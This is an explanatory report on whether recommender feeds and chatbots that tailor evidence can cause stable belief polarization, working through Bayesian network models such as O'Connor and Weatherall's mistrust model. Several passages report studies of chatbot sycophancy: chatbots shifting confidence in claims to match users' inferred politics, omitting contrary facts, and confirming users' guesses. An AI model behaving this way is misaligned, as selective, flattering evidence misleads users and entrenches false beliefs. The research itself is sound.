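# Whether recommender systems and chatbots that tailor evidence can cause stable belief polarization

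## What does the question ask, and what must a reader know first?

Suppose one person thinks a vaccine is probably safe, another thinks it probably isn't, and each discusses it with a chatbot. If the chatbot's answers depend on which way the person already leans, the two get different evidence about the same vaccine. *AI Pandering* (2026) found something like this in ChatGPT and Grok. In the study, language models played liberal and conservative users, who never stated their politics, in conversations about vaccine safety, immigration and election integrity. The chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical factual claims depending on the politics that the user's remarks suggested, and they recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative users.

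The question of whether tailored evidence can permanently split a population belongs to network epistemology, which studies, mostly by simulation, how groups learn when their members gather evidence and share it through a network. In the standard models, people who share what they find end up agreeing. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes an exception, in which a group stays divided over a matter of fact because its members mistrust evidence from people they disagree with. The members of that group are colleagues who show each other all their evidence, whereas a feed or chatbot selects or composes what each user sees. Whether this makes a lasting split more likely is an open question.

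A *recommender system* is software that picks or ranks items for each user, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that user will watch or read. TikTok's feed is a clear example because the algorithm, more than the user, decides which video comes next. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) audits how that feed distributes political videos according to what an account has already watched. In this report, a *chatbot* is a program that uses a large language model to write a new reply to whatever the user types.

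*Tailoring* means choosing or generating the evidence a user sees according to what that user already believes, and it doesn't require falsehood. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled the tobacco industry's propaganda and found that honestly obtained results can leave an audience nearly certain of something false if a propagandist chooses which results to pass on. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, and it too can work by omission. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian news agency, reported on a "chameleon index" that measures how far different language models shift their answers toward the user's views. The shifted answers contained no factual errors, but they left out facts and opinions that conflicted with what the user preferred to think.

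### Which kind of polarization

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of "polarization" and say their list is incomplete. Several of the nine measure how opinions are spread along a scale at a given moment, such as how far apart the extremes are or how many empty gaps separate the clusters. The distinctions that matter most for feeds and chatbots are coarser than these.

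Psychologists often use "polarization" to mean *opposed updating*, in which two people look at the same evidence and move in opposite directions. In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave students for and against the death penalty the same mixed studies on whether it deters murder. Both camps reported becoming more convinced. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that opposed updating occurs, but infrequently. They distinguish it from a milder change that can look similar in the data, in which people who started out neutral form a moderate opinion.

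*Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme by talking to each other, even without an opposing group. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after discussing it among themselves (Sunstein, 1999, *The Law of Group Polarization*). According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, researchers have found the effect in hundreds of studies across more than a dozen countries.

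*Affective polarization* is dislike of the other side. Neumann, quoting a 2012 paper by Iyengar and colleagues, defines it as "the extent to which partisans view each other as a disliked out-group". Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question about how warmly people feel toward a party or its supporters. Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues (2026), in *The evolving study of political polarization*, treat it as a separate dimension from disagreement over issues. Two neighbours can dislike each other's party and still agree about the vaccine. However, *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that the people who feel this dislike most strongly are also the most likely to hold factual beliefs that suit their attitudes. Its data can't show whether the dislike causes those beliefs or results from them.

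Polarization here means a lasting split in belief. O'Connor and Weatherall use the word for subgroups that hold stably opposing beliefs, even where there is a fact of the matter. In *stable polarization*, the subgroups would keep their opposing beliefs however long the process ran. A split that may last a long time but ends in agreement is *transient polarization*. None of the other phenomena guarantees a stable split, because people can grow more extreme or more hostile and still eventually agree. A split can also be stable without anyone moving the wrong way on good evidence, since it is enough for one side to stop changing its beliefs.

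It is hard to observe whether polarization is stable or transient. A survey on a single day can show two camps, but it can't show whether they would still be there after another ten years of evidence. Formal models matter to the question largely because we can work out whether anything could still change the beliefs that people in the model have reached.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 to 1. The credence they hold before new evidence arrives is their *prior*. Bayes' rule gives the credence they should hold afterwards, and it is easiest to use with odds. A credence of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a credence of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The rule is then:

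**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, someone has credence 0.6 that option B is better than option A, which succeeds half the time. B might be a new drug and A the old one. The person knows that B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, but not which. They try B ten times and it succeeds seven times.

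Each success is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable if B is the better option than if it is the worse one, and the reverse holds for each failure. The three failures therefore cancel three of the successes, leaving four, so the likelihood ratio for the whole batch is 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. Multiplying the old odds of 1.5 by this ratio gives new odds of about 7.59, which correspond to a credence of 7.59/8.59, or about 0.88.

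Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The *log-odds* of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds. They are zero at a credence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. In the example, the person starts with log-odds of 0.405, each success adds 0.405, and each failure subtracts 0.405. Four net successes bring the log-odds to about 2.03, which again corresponds to a credence of 0.88.

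The size of the step depends on how different the two possibilities are. If B succeeded either 51% or 49% of the time, a success would add only 0.04 to the log-odds, and seven successes in ten would raise the credence from 0.6 to only about 0.64. When the possibilities are nearly equal, it takes a lot of evidence to tell them apart, and a misleading run of results can last a long time.

Log-odds also make it easy to see how shared evidence affects a disagreement. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.3 and sees the same ten trials. The sceptic gains 1.62, just as the optimist did, and ends at about 0.68. The gap between them in log-odds stays the same, but if B succeeds 60% of the time, every further ten trials add 0.81 to both of them on average. Both therefore move toward certainty, where a fixed gap in log-odds is a negligible difference in credence. So two people who start with some doubt and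 apply Bayes' rule in the same way to the same evidence can't stay on opposite sides while informative evidence keeps coming. For the split to last, the evidence has to stop, or the two people have to receive different evidence or weigh it differently.

### Why a group that shares its results ends in agreement

The economists Bala and Goyal put learners of roughly this kind into a network in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998). The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted their model to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), and most later work on the subject, including O'Connor and Weatherall's, starts from his version.

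The model consists of agents (simulated people) who repeatedly choose between two options. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, succeeding with probability 0.5 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, but the agents know only that the probability is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, agents with a credence above 0.5 use B and the rest use A. They see how often their option succeeded, share the results with their neighbours in the network, and use Bayes' rule to update their credences on their own and their neighbours' results. Agents who believe the truth earn more on average because B succeeds more often, and this difference is called the *payoff advantage*.

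Bala and Goyal (1996) acknowledge two simplifications in the working-paper version of *Learning from Neighbors*. Agents always take the option that currently looks best, so they never try B just to learn about it. They also learn only from their neighbours' results, and infer nothing from which option a neighbour chose.

An agent who uses A learns nothing about B, because A succeeds half the time whether B is better or worse. Every result from A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes only the old drug learns nothing about the new one. In the model, all the evidence about B comes from agents who favour it, so if they all stop using B, no one gets any more evidence.

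The agreement result follows fairly directly. Suppose one agent keeps using B forever. Her neighbours keep seeing results from B, and because B really is better, those results eventually push their credences above 0.5 and keep them there. They then use B too, so their own neighbours see its results, and in a *connected* network, where a chain of neighbours leads from any agent to any other, B spreads to everyone. If no agent keeps using B forever, everyone ends up using A. A connected network therefore can't stay permanently split between the two. Bala and Goyal prove a more general version, in which all agents in a connected society get the same payoff in the long run. Zollman ran each simulation until every agent used A or every agent had a credence above 0.9999 that B was better, and every group reached one of those two endings.

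The group can agree on the wrong option, however. Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. Two of them favour it enough to test it, and both get mildly discouraging results, each with probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four then update on both results:

| Researcher | Credence before | Treatment tested | Credence after |
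|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 |

Nobody will test the new treatment again, so nobody will discover the mistake. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The four researchers still have different credences, but all of them are below 0.5, so this is a false consensus, not a split. Sharing results contributed to it. If D had not heard about C's result, D's credence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have run another experiment.

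Any finite group runs some risk of this, because there is always some chance of a string of failures long enough to discourage even its most optimistic member. Bala and Goyal show that an infinite group can fail too. They imagine an endless line of agents who each see the person on either side, plus a "Royal Family" of five whom everybody sees. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of B, with credences between 0.5 and 0.69, and B's true success rate is 0.6. There is a 0.4⁵ chance, about 1%, that all five royals fail on the first try. If they do, each agent sees five failures against at most three successes nearby, and the whole society abandons B at once. Without the Royal Family, the same society settles on B with probability 1.

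Zollman found a similar pattern in small groups. Agents in a ring, who saw only their two neighbors' results, settled on the better option more often than agents who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. In a ring, an unlucky run of results influences only nearby agents at first, while others keep testing B. This temporary diversity helps the group find the better option before everyone's beliefs converge.

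Bramson and colleagues recall that Robert Abelson noticed in 1964 that models in which people influence each other nearly always end in agreement. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to produce the divided communities that researchers found in the field. In the Bala and Goyal model, agents take each other's results at face value, and no one filters the results they share. O'Connor and Weatherall kept the open sharing but dropped the assumption that agents take each other's results at face value.

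## How can a group stay split when the true belief pays better?

O'Connor and Weatherall built their model with a medical dispute in mind. In the mid-1970s the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified a new illness among people around Lyme, Connecticut, who had joint pain, extreme fatigue and headaches. Researchers later traced it to a bacterium carried by ticks, and antibiotics helped many patients. By the 1990s Steere had begun to argue that doctors were using the diagnosis as a catch-all for symptoms they couldn't explain, and were prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. He was receiving death threats from people with Lyme disease.

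Doctors and patients have disagreed since then about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, and whether longer courses help people who remain ill. Thousands of patients and the "Lyme-literate" physicians who treat them answer yes to both, citing studies in which macaques still tested positive after intense treatment. Steere and most other physicians attribute the lasting symptoms to damage from the earlier infection, or to other poorly understood conditions such as fibromyalgia, and they point to randomized trials in which long-term antibiotics did not help these patients.

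Both camps treat people with Lyme disease, read the same articles, and want to relieve patients' suffering, so a difference in values doesn't explain this split well. But they don't trust each other. Mainstream physicians tend to regard Lyme-literate physicians as quacks, and the Lyme-literate physicians suspect Steere and his collaborators of serving industry. Each camp has the other's evidence but gives it little weight. O'Connor and Weatherall wanted to know whether this distrust alone could keep a community divided.

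### Updating on a report from someone you partly trust

The agents in the model choose between A and B as before, and everyone sees everyone's results. Only the updating is different. Bayes' rule treats a piece of evidence as something that certainly happened. For evidence that may not have happened as reported, O'Connor and Weatherall use a more general rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose a colleague reports a result E, and let c be the listener's credence, after hearing the report, that E really occurred. If H is the claim that B is better, Jeffrey's rule is:

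**new credence in H = c × P(H | E) + (1 − c) × P(H | not E)**

P(H | E) is the credence in H that Bayes' rule would give if E were certain, and P(H | not E) is the credence it would give if E were certainly false. When c is 1, Jeffrey's rule and Bayes' rule give the same credence.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't fix c, so the model needs a second formula for trust. O'Connor and Weatherall make c fall as the two people's beliefs move apart. Let d be the distance between their credences, and let P(E) be how probable the listener thought the result was before hearing of it. In the version where agents ignore distant peers:

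**c = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))**

Here m is the *mistrust multiplier*, which sets how fast trust falls as beliefs diverge. Two people with identical credences have d = 0, so c = 1 and they trust each other's results completely. Once d × m reaches 1, c equals P(E), the probability the listener gave the result before hearing the report, so her credence in H doesn't change.

The second version removes the limit on d × m:

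**c = max(1 − d × m × (1 − P(E)), 0)**

If d × m is greater than 1, c drops below P(E). The listener takes the colleague's report as a reason to doubt that the result occurred, so a report that favors B lowers her credence in B. O'Connor and Weatherall call this *anti-updating*.

They defend the basic idea by arguing that a scientist can't directly observe how reliable her colleagues are. Her own beliefs are her best guide to what is true, so a colleague who has reached a very different conclusion seems unreliable to her. An agent in the model discounts results from a colleague with distant beliefs whichever way those results point. This differs from confirmation bias, in which people are less critical of evidence that suits them.

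In the earlier example, seven successes in ten took the optimist from 0.6 to 0.88 and the sceptic from 0.3 to 0.68 under Bayes' rule. Their starting credences differ by d = 0.3, so if m = 2, d × m = 0.6. Before the report, the sceptic gave exactly seven successes a probability of about 0.094, so c = 1 − 0.6 × 0.906, or about 0.457. Her credence should be 0.685 if the seven successes certainly happened and 0.260 if they certainly didn't. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives her a new credence of 0.457 × 0.685 + 0.543 × 0.260, or about 0.45.

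Both people have moved toward the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43. The gap in log-odds has also grown, from 1.25 to 2.21. Shared evidence under Bayes' rule would have left the log-odds gap unchanged.

There is a simpler way to see what the sceptic did. Bayes' rule would have raised her credence by 0.385, and it actually rose by 0.154, which is 40% of that. The 40% is 1 − d × m. Substituting the trust formula into Jeffrey's rule makes P(E) cancel out, so that whenever d × m is at most 1:

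**new credence = old credence + (1 − d × m) × (Bayesian credence − old credence)**

Mistrust therefore shortens each step, and the steps stop once d × m reaches 1. In the next round the distance is 0.43, and the sceptic will move only 14% as far as they would under Bayes' rule.

If the optimist's later batches each bring six successes in ten, which is B's average, three more of them take the sceptic to just over 0.50. She then starts trying B herself, and she trusts her own results completely. But if she had started at 0.25 instead of 0.3, the first seven successes would have taken her to 0.36 and the optimist to 0.88. The distance between them would then be 0.52, which already puts d × m above 1. She would ignore everything the optimist reported from then on, and the distance would grow as the optimist became more certain.

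She would do worse with anti-updating. A second batch of seven successes would lower her credence from 0.36 to 0.35, and a third to 0.30.

### What the simulations found

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents. B's success rate ranged from 0.501 to 0.8, m ranged from 0 to 3, and each agent made between 1 and 100 trials per round. They used only complete networks, in which everyone sees everyone else's results, so a split couldn't come from unequal access to evidence. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They stopped a run when every credence was above 0.99 (true consensus), when every credence was below 0.5 (false consensus), or when the group had reached stable polarization. In the version where agents ignore distant peers, stable polarization meant that every agent either had a credence above 0.99 or preferred A and was too far from all the believers to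 learn from them.

In that version, about 50% of runs over all settings ended in polarization, 40% in true consensus and 10% in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the choice of settings. For example, no run with m at or below 1 can end in a stable split, so including more low values of m would have produced fewer splits. The contrast with m = 0, where every run ended in consensus, matters more than the exact percentages.

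The mistrust multiplier had the strongest effect on how often groups split. The distance at which influence ends is 1/m, which determines how sceptical someone must be to ignore a colleague who is practically certain that B is better:

| m | Distance at which influence ends | Credence at or below which an agent ignores a colleague who is practically certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (never reached) | none |
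| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With m = 1.1, only someone who has almost ruled B out can hold on to that view indefinitely. When m is 2 or more, once the others are certain that B is better, they can't influence anyone who still prefers A. An agent with credence 0.6 and m = 3 also ignores them, but she prefers B, so she can learn from her own trials.

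Larger groups polarized slightly more often, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one person the others never persuade. A higher success rate for B made polarization less common, but when m was high enough, groups split in almost all runs even if B was much better.

Mistrust also increased the number of people who ended up wrong. When m is low, most of the group comes to hold the true belief, and a polarized run ends with only a few doubters. As m rises, more of the initial sceptics remain sceptical. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) used a later version of the model with more than one belief and found that the share of the population holding the false belief in polarized runs approached one half.

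With m = 1, every group eventually agreed, but took two or three times as long on average as a group with no mistrust. Before agreeing, a group could go through transient polarization, with some members above 0.99 and the rest below 0.5. The formula for the shortened step shows why this split can last. If a sceptic with a credence of 0.01 hears an average batch of ten trials from a colleague close to certainty, Bayes' rule would raise her credence to 0.022, but with m = 1 it rises only to 0.0101.

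Anti-updating produced slightly more polarization than ignoring did, and usually more false belief. The doubters' credences fell toward zero instead of settling at a range of low values. Moderate sceptics were also affected. Evidence from other moderates might have persuaded them, but when confident believers report good results for B, an anti-updating sceptic becomes less confident in B, and this can outweigh the effect of the moderates' evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall found a few cases, mostly in small groups, where the community did slightly better with anti-updating.

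### Why better results don't win over the doubters

Agents who use B succeed more often, but the doubters in the model can't tell that they are doing worse, because using A reveals nothing about B. If B succeeds 60% of the time, a doubter loses one success in every ten tries, but she could learn this only from the believers' results. Weatherall and O'Connor point out in the paper on several beliefs that people with inaccurate beliefs are ignoring exactly those whose evidence would make their beliefs more accurate.

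The payoff advantage therefore affects a doubter's belief only indirectly, because B's success rate also determines how clear the evidence is. Suppose B succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, and the optimist gets eight successes in ten. The likelihood ratio is now 4⁶, or 4,096, and Bayes' rule would take almost anyone close to certainty. With m = 2, the sceptic at 0.3 moves 40% of the way there and lands at 0.58, so one batch is enough to make her try B. A sceptic at 0.1 is 0.5 away from the optimist, so d × m is exactly 1 and she doesn't move at all, however strong the evidence is.

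This is also why a stable split requires influence to reach zero at some distance. If a doubter always gives believers' results some weight, however small, an average batch raises her credence slightly. Because the batches keep coming, she will eventually pass 0.5 and begin testing B. O'Connor and Weatherall checked this with a trust function that fell steeply with distance but never reached zero. Polarization was no longer stable, although the groups took so much longer to agree that it could still be stable in practice.

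Even the stable splits are only approximately stable. A believer at 0.99 could in principle have a run of failures long enough to bring her credence back within a doubter's range, but this becomes less likely as the believers approach certainty.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that their two trust formulas are arbitrary. They tried others, including a logistic curve and an exponential one, and got similar results as long as influence disappeared at some distance. The results therefore depend much more on this cutoff than on the formula's exact shape. Whether the model describes real people depends on whether they ever stop listening completely, or come so close that the difference wouldn't show within a lifetime.

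Some experiments support the assumption that trust falls with disagreement. Weatherall and O'Connor cite one by Marks and colleagues (2019), in which people were less willing to trust someone with a good record on an academic task if they thought that person didn't share their political beliefs. The philosopher Erik Olsson, in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (2020), cites experiments by Collins and colleagues (2018) in which people lowered their estimate of a source's reliability when it made a claim they hadn't expected. But these results don't show that trust falls to zero, so they are as compatible with m = 0.5, where groups always agree in the end, as with m = 2. For anti-updating, O'Connor and Weatherall cite Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), who found that conservatives became more sceptical of climate change after learning about the scientific consensus on it. That finding concerns one highly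 political question and doesn't establish that doctors or scientists generally move the wrong way in response to evidence.

O'Connor and Weatherall's measure of polarization is also generous. A group of twenty counts as polarized whether it has a single permanent dissenter or is divided ten to ten. They chose this to avoid setting an arbitrary minimum size for a camp. In the later paper they point out that a small minority can matter, as when a few people who refuse vaccines create a serious public health risk. That is a good reason to care about lone dissenters, but the 50% figure doesn't show how often a community divides into two large camps. The finding that the false camp grows with m is more informative about that.

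The agents also have only two options. Assaad argues in *Multi-Option Polarization* (2025) that this is a serious limitation of most models in the field, since elections and scientific controversies often involve more. In one of Assaad's simulations, fifty agents each saw five of fifty pieces of evidence. With more options, the agents were less likely to agree on a favourite, but their beliefs about each option were less extreme and closer together. Assaad's agents don't mistrust each other, so this doesn't show what would happen in O'Connor and Weatherall's model with three or four treatments. It does suggest that having only two options makes disagreements look sharper.

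#### Are the agents rational?

O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that discounting by distance is reasonable, not that it is "rational with a capital 'R'". They say that if your uncle believes that quartz in the ground aligns your aura, you have good reason to be wary of his documents about Hillary Clinton murdering journalists. Assaad and Hahn (2024) write in *Rational Polarization* that the rule doesn't seem particularly rational.

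One way to test the mistrust rule is to change the order of the evidence. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.5 and m is 2. Two colleagues, both at 0.8 throughout, send her reports on different days, one with seven successes in ten and the other with three. The reports cancel out under Bayes' rule, so she ends at 0.5 whichever comes first. Under the mistrust rule, she moves to 0.63 and then to 0.38 if the better result comes first, but to 0.37 and then to 0.42 if the worse result does. The order matters because the first report changes how far her credence is from the second colleague's, and so how much she trusts him, even though nothing about him has changed.

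O'Connor and Weatherall note that one can reinterpret any single update as ordinary Bayesian reasoning by someone with suitable views about how often her colleague reports things that didn't happen. But in the example, her views about the colleague's honesty would then have to change each time her opinion of the treatment changed.

According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ideally rational agents can polarize even if they share an endless and growing stream of evidence. Agents who start with different background assumptions can also read the same result in opposite ways. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents can't do this because they all agree on how probable each result would be if B were better and if it were worse, so mistrust alone has to produce the split in their model.

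Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* raises a different problem for rational explanations. People sort themselves by ideology, so we can often predict which way their beliefs will move, but a Bayesian always expects new evidence to leave her credence unchanged on average. The ignoring version of the mistrust rule doesn't solve this problem. It shrinks each change in belief by a proportion the agent knows in advance, so an expected change of zero remains zero.

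### When mistrust helps

The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model are all honest and competent, so the model can represent the harms of mistrust but not its benefits. Weatherall's lecture slides, *Polarization and Factionalization*, list this as a major limitation. The damage that mistrust does in the model therefore doesn't show that scientists should treat all evidence alike.

Holman and Bruner (2015) modelled the opposite situation by adding an "intransigently biased agent" to a similar network. This agent tests only the worse option and gets inflated results, as an industry-funded researcher might. When the others took all results at face value, the biased agent misled the community. Holman and Bruner then let the others give less weight to a colleague whose results looked too improbable given their own beliefs, and the community did much better. The biased agent still influenced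 some agents early on, and its results then looked plausible to them, so a form of polarization could remain.

Holman and Bruner's agents decide whom to trust by comparing a colleague's results with what they expect to see, while O'Connor and Weatherall's agents compare only the colleague's opinion with their own. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a third rule, which is to distrust sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's. Under this rule, agents would trust an honest believer in B, because her results look like those of everyone else who tries B, but would distrust a company that publishes only its most favourable trials. The rule takes more work than comparing opinions, and it depends on most sources being honest.

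They also suggest that a neutral group of researchers could review the evidence on Lyme disease, in the hope that people who distrust the other side would listen to someone closer to their own view. The model supports this. The sceptic who got stuck at 0.36 ignores a colleague at 0.88, but if a panel with credence 0.6 reported seven successes in ten, she would move to 0.56 and begin trying B herself. The split was stable only because nobody in the group held an intermediate view and had evidence to share. But the panel has to reach her before its own credence rises above 0.86, because beyond that she would ignore it too.

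### Other models of a lasting split

Olsson had already obtained polarization among agents who learn about a matter of fact, in Laputa, a model he developed with Staffan Angere. Its agents exchange assertions but never their data. As Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, an agent asserts a claim when its credence is above a threshold, such as 0.8, denies it when its credence is below 0.2, and otherwise says nothing. Listeners use Bayes' rule to revise both their credence in the claim and their opinion of the speaker.

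In Olsson's example, Mary's credence in a claim is 0.75 and John's is 0.25. Both think a source is probably no better than a coin toss, but might be somewhat reliable or somewhat biased. The source asserts the claim. Their credences stay the same, but Mary trusts the source slightly more because she heard what she expected, while John trusts it slightly less. When the source repeats the claim, Mary's credence rises. John now thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so he takes the assertion as evidence against the claim, and his credence falls. After twenty rounds, Mary is almost certain the claim is true and John is almost certain it is false.

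Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel's *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (2018) shows that groups in Olsson's framework polarize under a broad range of circumstances. By Olsson's account, they simulated 285 kinds of group, all of which polarized to some degree, most to the maximum. They blame the model because agents in Laputa who meet disagreement don't also start to doubt their own investigations, as they think agents should. Olsson replies that groups still polarize when nobody investigates anything, so adding such doubt wouldn't prevent polarization. Assaad and Hahn object instead that agents count the same evidence twice when they hear from two friends who both rely on it. Pallavicini and colleagues had found that groups still reached maximal polarization when agents couldn't repeat themselves without new information. That rules out mere repetition as the cause, but two friends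 could still be passing on what they learned from a common source.

Laputa explains disputes like the one over Lyme disease less well than O'Connor and Weatherall's model does, because doctors in that dispute can read each other's studies. It is easier to see how people could stay divided if they only ever hear yes or no from each other.

In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) replaced the mistrust with a wish to fit in. An agent estimates how often each option succeeds, adds a bonus for each neighbour who chose that option in the last round, subtracts a penalty for each who didn't, and picks the option with the higher total. A similar wish may have influenced Ignaz Semmelweis's colleagues in Vienna in the 1840s, who refused to adopt handwashing after he showed that it greatly reduced deaths in his maternity clinic.

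Conformity produced stable polarization in "clumpy" networks, which consist of two tightly knit groups with a single link between them. It didn't in complete networks, where everyone feels the same pressure. When the wish to conform was strong enough, 25% to 50% of runs in clumpy networks ended in a split. In the group that uses A, the agent with the link sees the other group's results and learns that B is better, but she keeps using A because her own group does. Agents share only the results of what they try themselves, so the rest of her group never finds out.

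The payoff advantage has more effect here than in the mistrust model. Each agent weighs the expected benefit of B against the social penalty for using it, so a large enough advantage can lead her to go against her group. In the mistrust model, a doubter doesn't make that comparison because she doesn't believe that B is better.

The paper on several beliefs keeps the mistrust but measures distance differently. Each agent has credences about two unrelated questions, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether genetically modified crops are. Trust depends on the straight-line distance between two agents' pairs of credences, which can be as large as √2, or about 1.41. Because agents who disagree about both questions can be farther apart, they need less mistrust per unit of distance to stop listening to each other, and a stable split becomes possible when m exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71, instead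 of 1.

In some of these runs the group was already fully split on the first question. People in opposite camps were always at least 1 apart, so with m = 1 they ignored each other on the second question from the start, even if their initial views on it were identical. Opinions on the two questions became correlated, although vaccines have no bearing on crops. At higher values of m the correlation weakened because the agents split into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor note that the first belief could equally be a fixed social identity, such as party membership, which makes the model relevant to political as well as scientific disputes. Freeborn (2024) examines how an agent's different beliefs might be related.

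In Assaad and Hahn's model, groups can polarize without mistrust or conformity. Its fifty agents all start with a belief of 0.5 in a claim, interpret every piece of evidence in the same correct way, remember everything and never count anything twice. Ten of them, chosen at random, each receive one of ten pieces of evidence, some for the claim and some against it. The agents then pass evidence along a network, one piece at a time. When they chose what to pass on at random, or favoured what they had heard most recently, all ten pieces eventually reached everyone and the group agreed in every run. When each agent passed on only the strongest piece of evidence for its current view, groups could polarize, and they polarized more in sparser networks.

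Assaad and Hahn's agents stay divided because no new evidence arrives. They can't investigate the question themselves, and once each has settled on its best argument, they stop passing on the rest of their evidence. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, the believers keep producing new results forever and everyone sees them, so the doubters stay wrong only if they ignore those results. Assaad and Hahn's agents would accept any piece of evidence that reached them, and they end up on opposite sides because of what the others chose to send.

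## Does the assumption of peer-to-peer sharing hold for feeds and chatbots?

The assumption mostly doesn't hold for feeds and chatbots. The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model run the trials themselves and report the results to each other. A patient who reads about a new drug in a feed, or asks a chatbot about it, gets her evidence from an intermediary that has run no trials and has some information about what she already thinks. The table compares the model with a feed and a chatbot that tailor evidence.

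| | Peers in the 2018 model | Tailoring feed | Tailoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | Agents who try B | Other people, whose posts the algorithm selects and ranks | The chatbot, which writes each reply from what others have found, or makes something up |
| Who sees it? | Everyone | The users the algorithm picks for each item | Usually one user |
| Is it a fair sample? | Yes | No, it depends on the user's past behaviour | No, it depends on what the user has said |
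| What does trust depend on? | The distance between two agents' beliefs | Who posted the item, and how well the feed has suited the user so far | How well the replies fit what the user expects |
| Is influence mutual? | Yes, each agent can persuade the other | No, clicks change what the feed shows, but the feed has no belief about the drug to revise | Hardly, the replies follow the user's view, and what she reports normally reaches nobody else |

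### Who gets which evidence

O'Connor and Weatherall used complete networks to rule out unequal access to evidence, which tailoring creates. They found that a group can split even when access is equal, but their results don't show how much more often tailoring would lead to a split.

They also note that mistrust could be described as a weight on each connection in the network, which changes as beliefs change. An agent who gives a colleague's results no weight learns nothing from him, just as if they had no connection. So a doctor who ignores the evidence and a user who never receives it may hold the same false belief for equally long. But if someone supplies the missing evidence, the user will learn from it and the doctor won't.

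A feed can also lower a doubter's credence, which like-minded peers in the model can't do. Doubters have no results from B to pass on, so a doubter who heard only from other doubters wouldn't change her credence. A feed can show her only the failures from believers' trials, so that her credence keeps falling even though every result is genuine.

A feed still depends on what people have posted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) contrasts this with chatbots, which generate content on demand. Someone who searches for the health risks of caffeine gets pages that others have already written and may run out of pages that support her view, but a chatbot can write her a new argument each time she asks.

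*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a sycophantic reply in two steps. The bot privately draws several facts that bear on a claim. It then gives whatever reply will most increase the user's belief in the view she just expressed, whether or not the reply is true. Even a bot that never lied could usually find a fact to support a user's false view. If each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and the bot draws four, there is an 87% chance that at least one points the other way.

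Batista and Griffiths tested what happens when evidence depends on the user's own guess. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them further sets. When the sets came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When the chatbot had no special instructions about which sets to give, 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% who found it when the chatbot was told to confirm their guesses.

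Instructions to contradict the guesses produced a rate of 14.1%, about half that of the random list. The random list seems to have helped mostly because its evidence didn't depend on the guesses. But the median participant finished in under six minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the mistaken guesses would have lasted.

### Why users keep trusting a tailored source

A tailored source stays close enough to the user's view that distance-based mistrust never cuts it off. With m = 2, a sceptic with credence 0.3 ignores a colleague at 0.9, but by the same rule a report from someone at 0.25 has 90% of its full effect on her. If her credence then falls to 0.2, the feed can show her posts by people at 0.15. A chatbot that mirrors her view seems to be at no distance from her, so she never starts to mistrust it.

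Gentzkow and Shapiro show in *Media Bias and Reputation* that agreement can be a good reason to trust a source. A Bayesian who doesn't know how good a source is will think better of it when its reports fit what she already expects, so a sensible user may not become suspicious of a source that always agrees with her.

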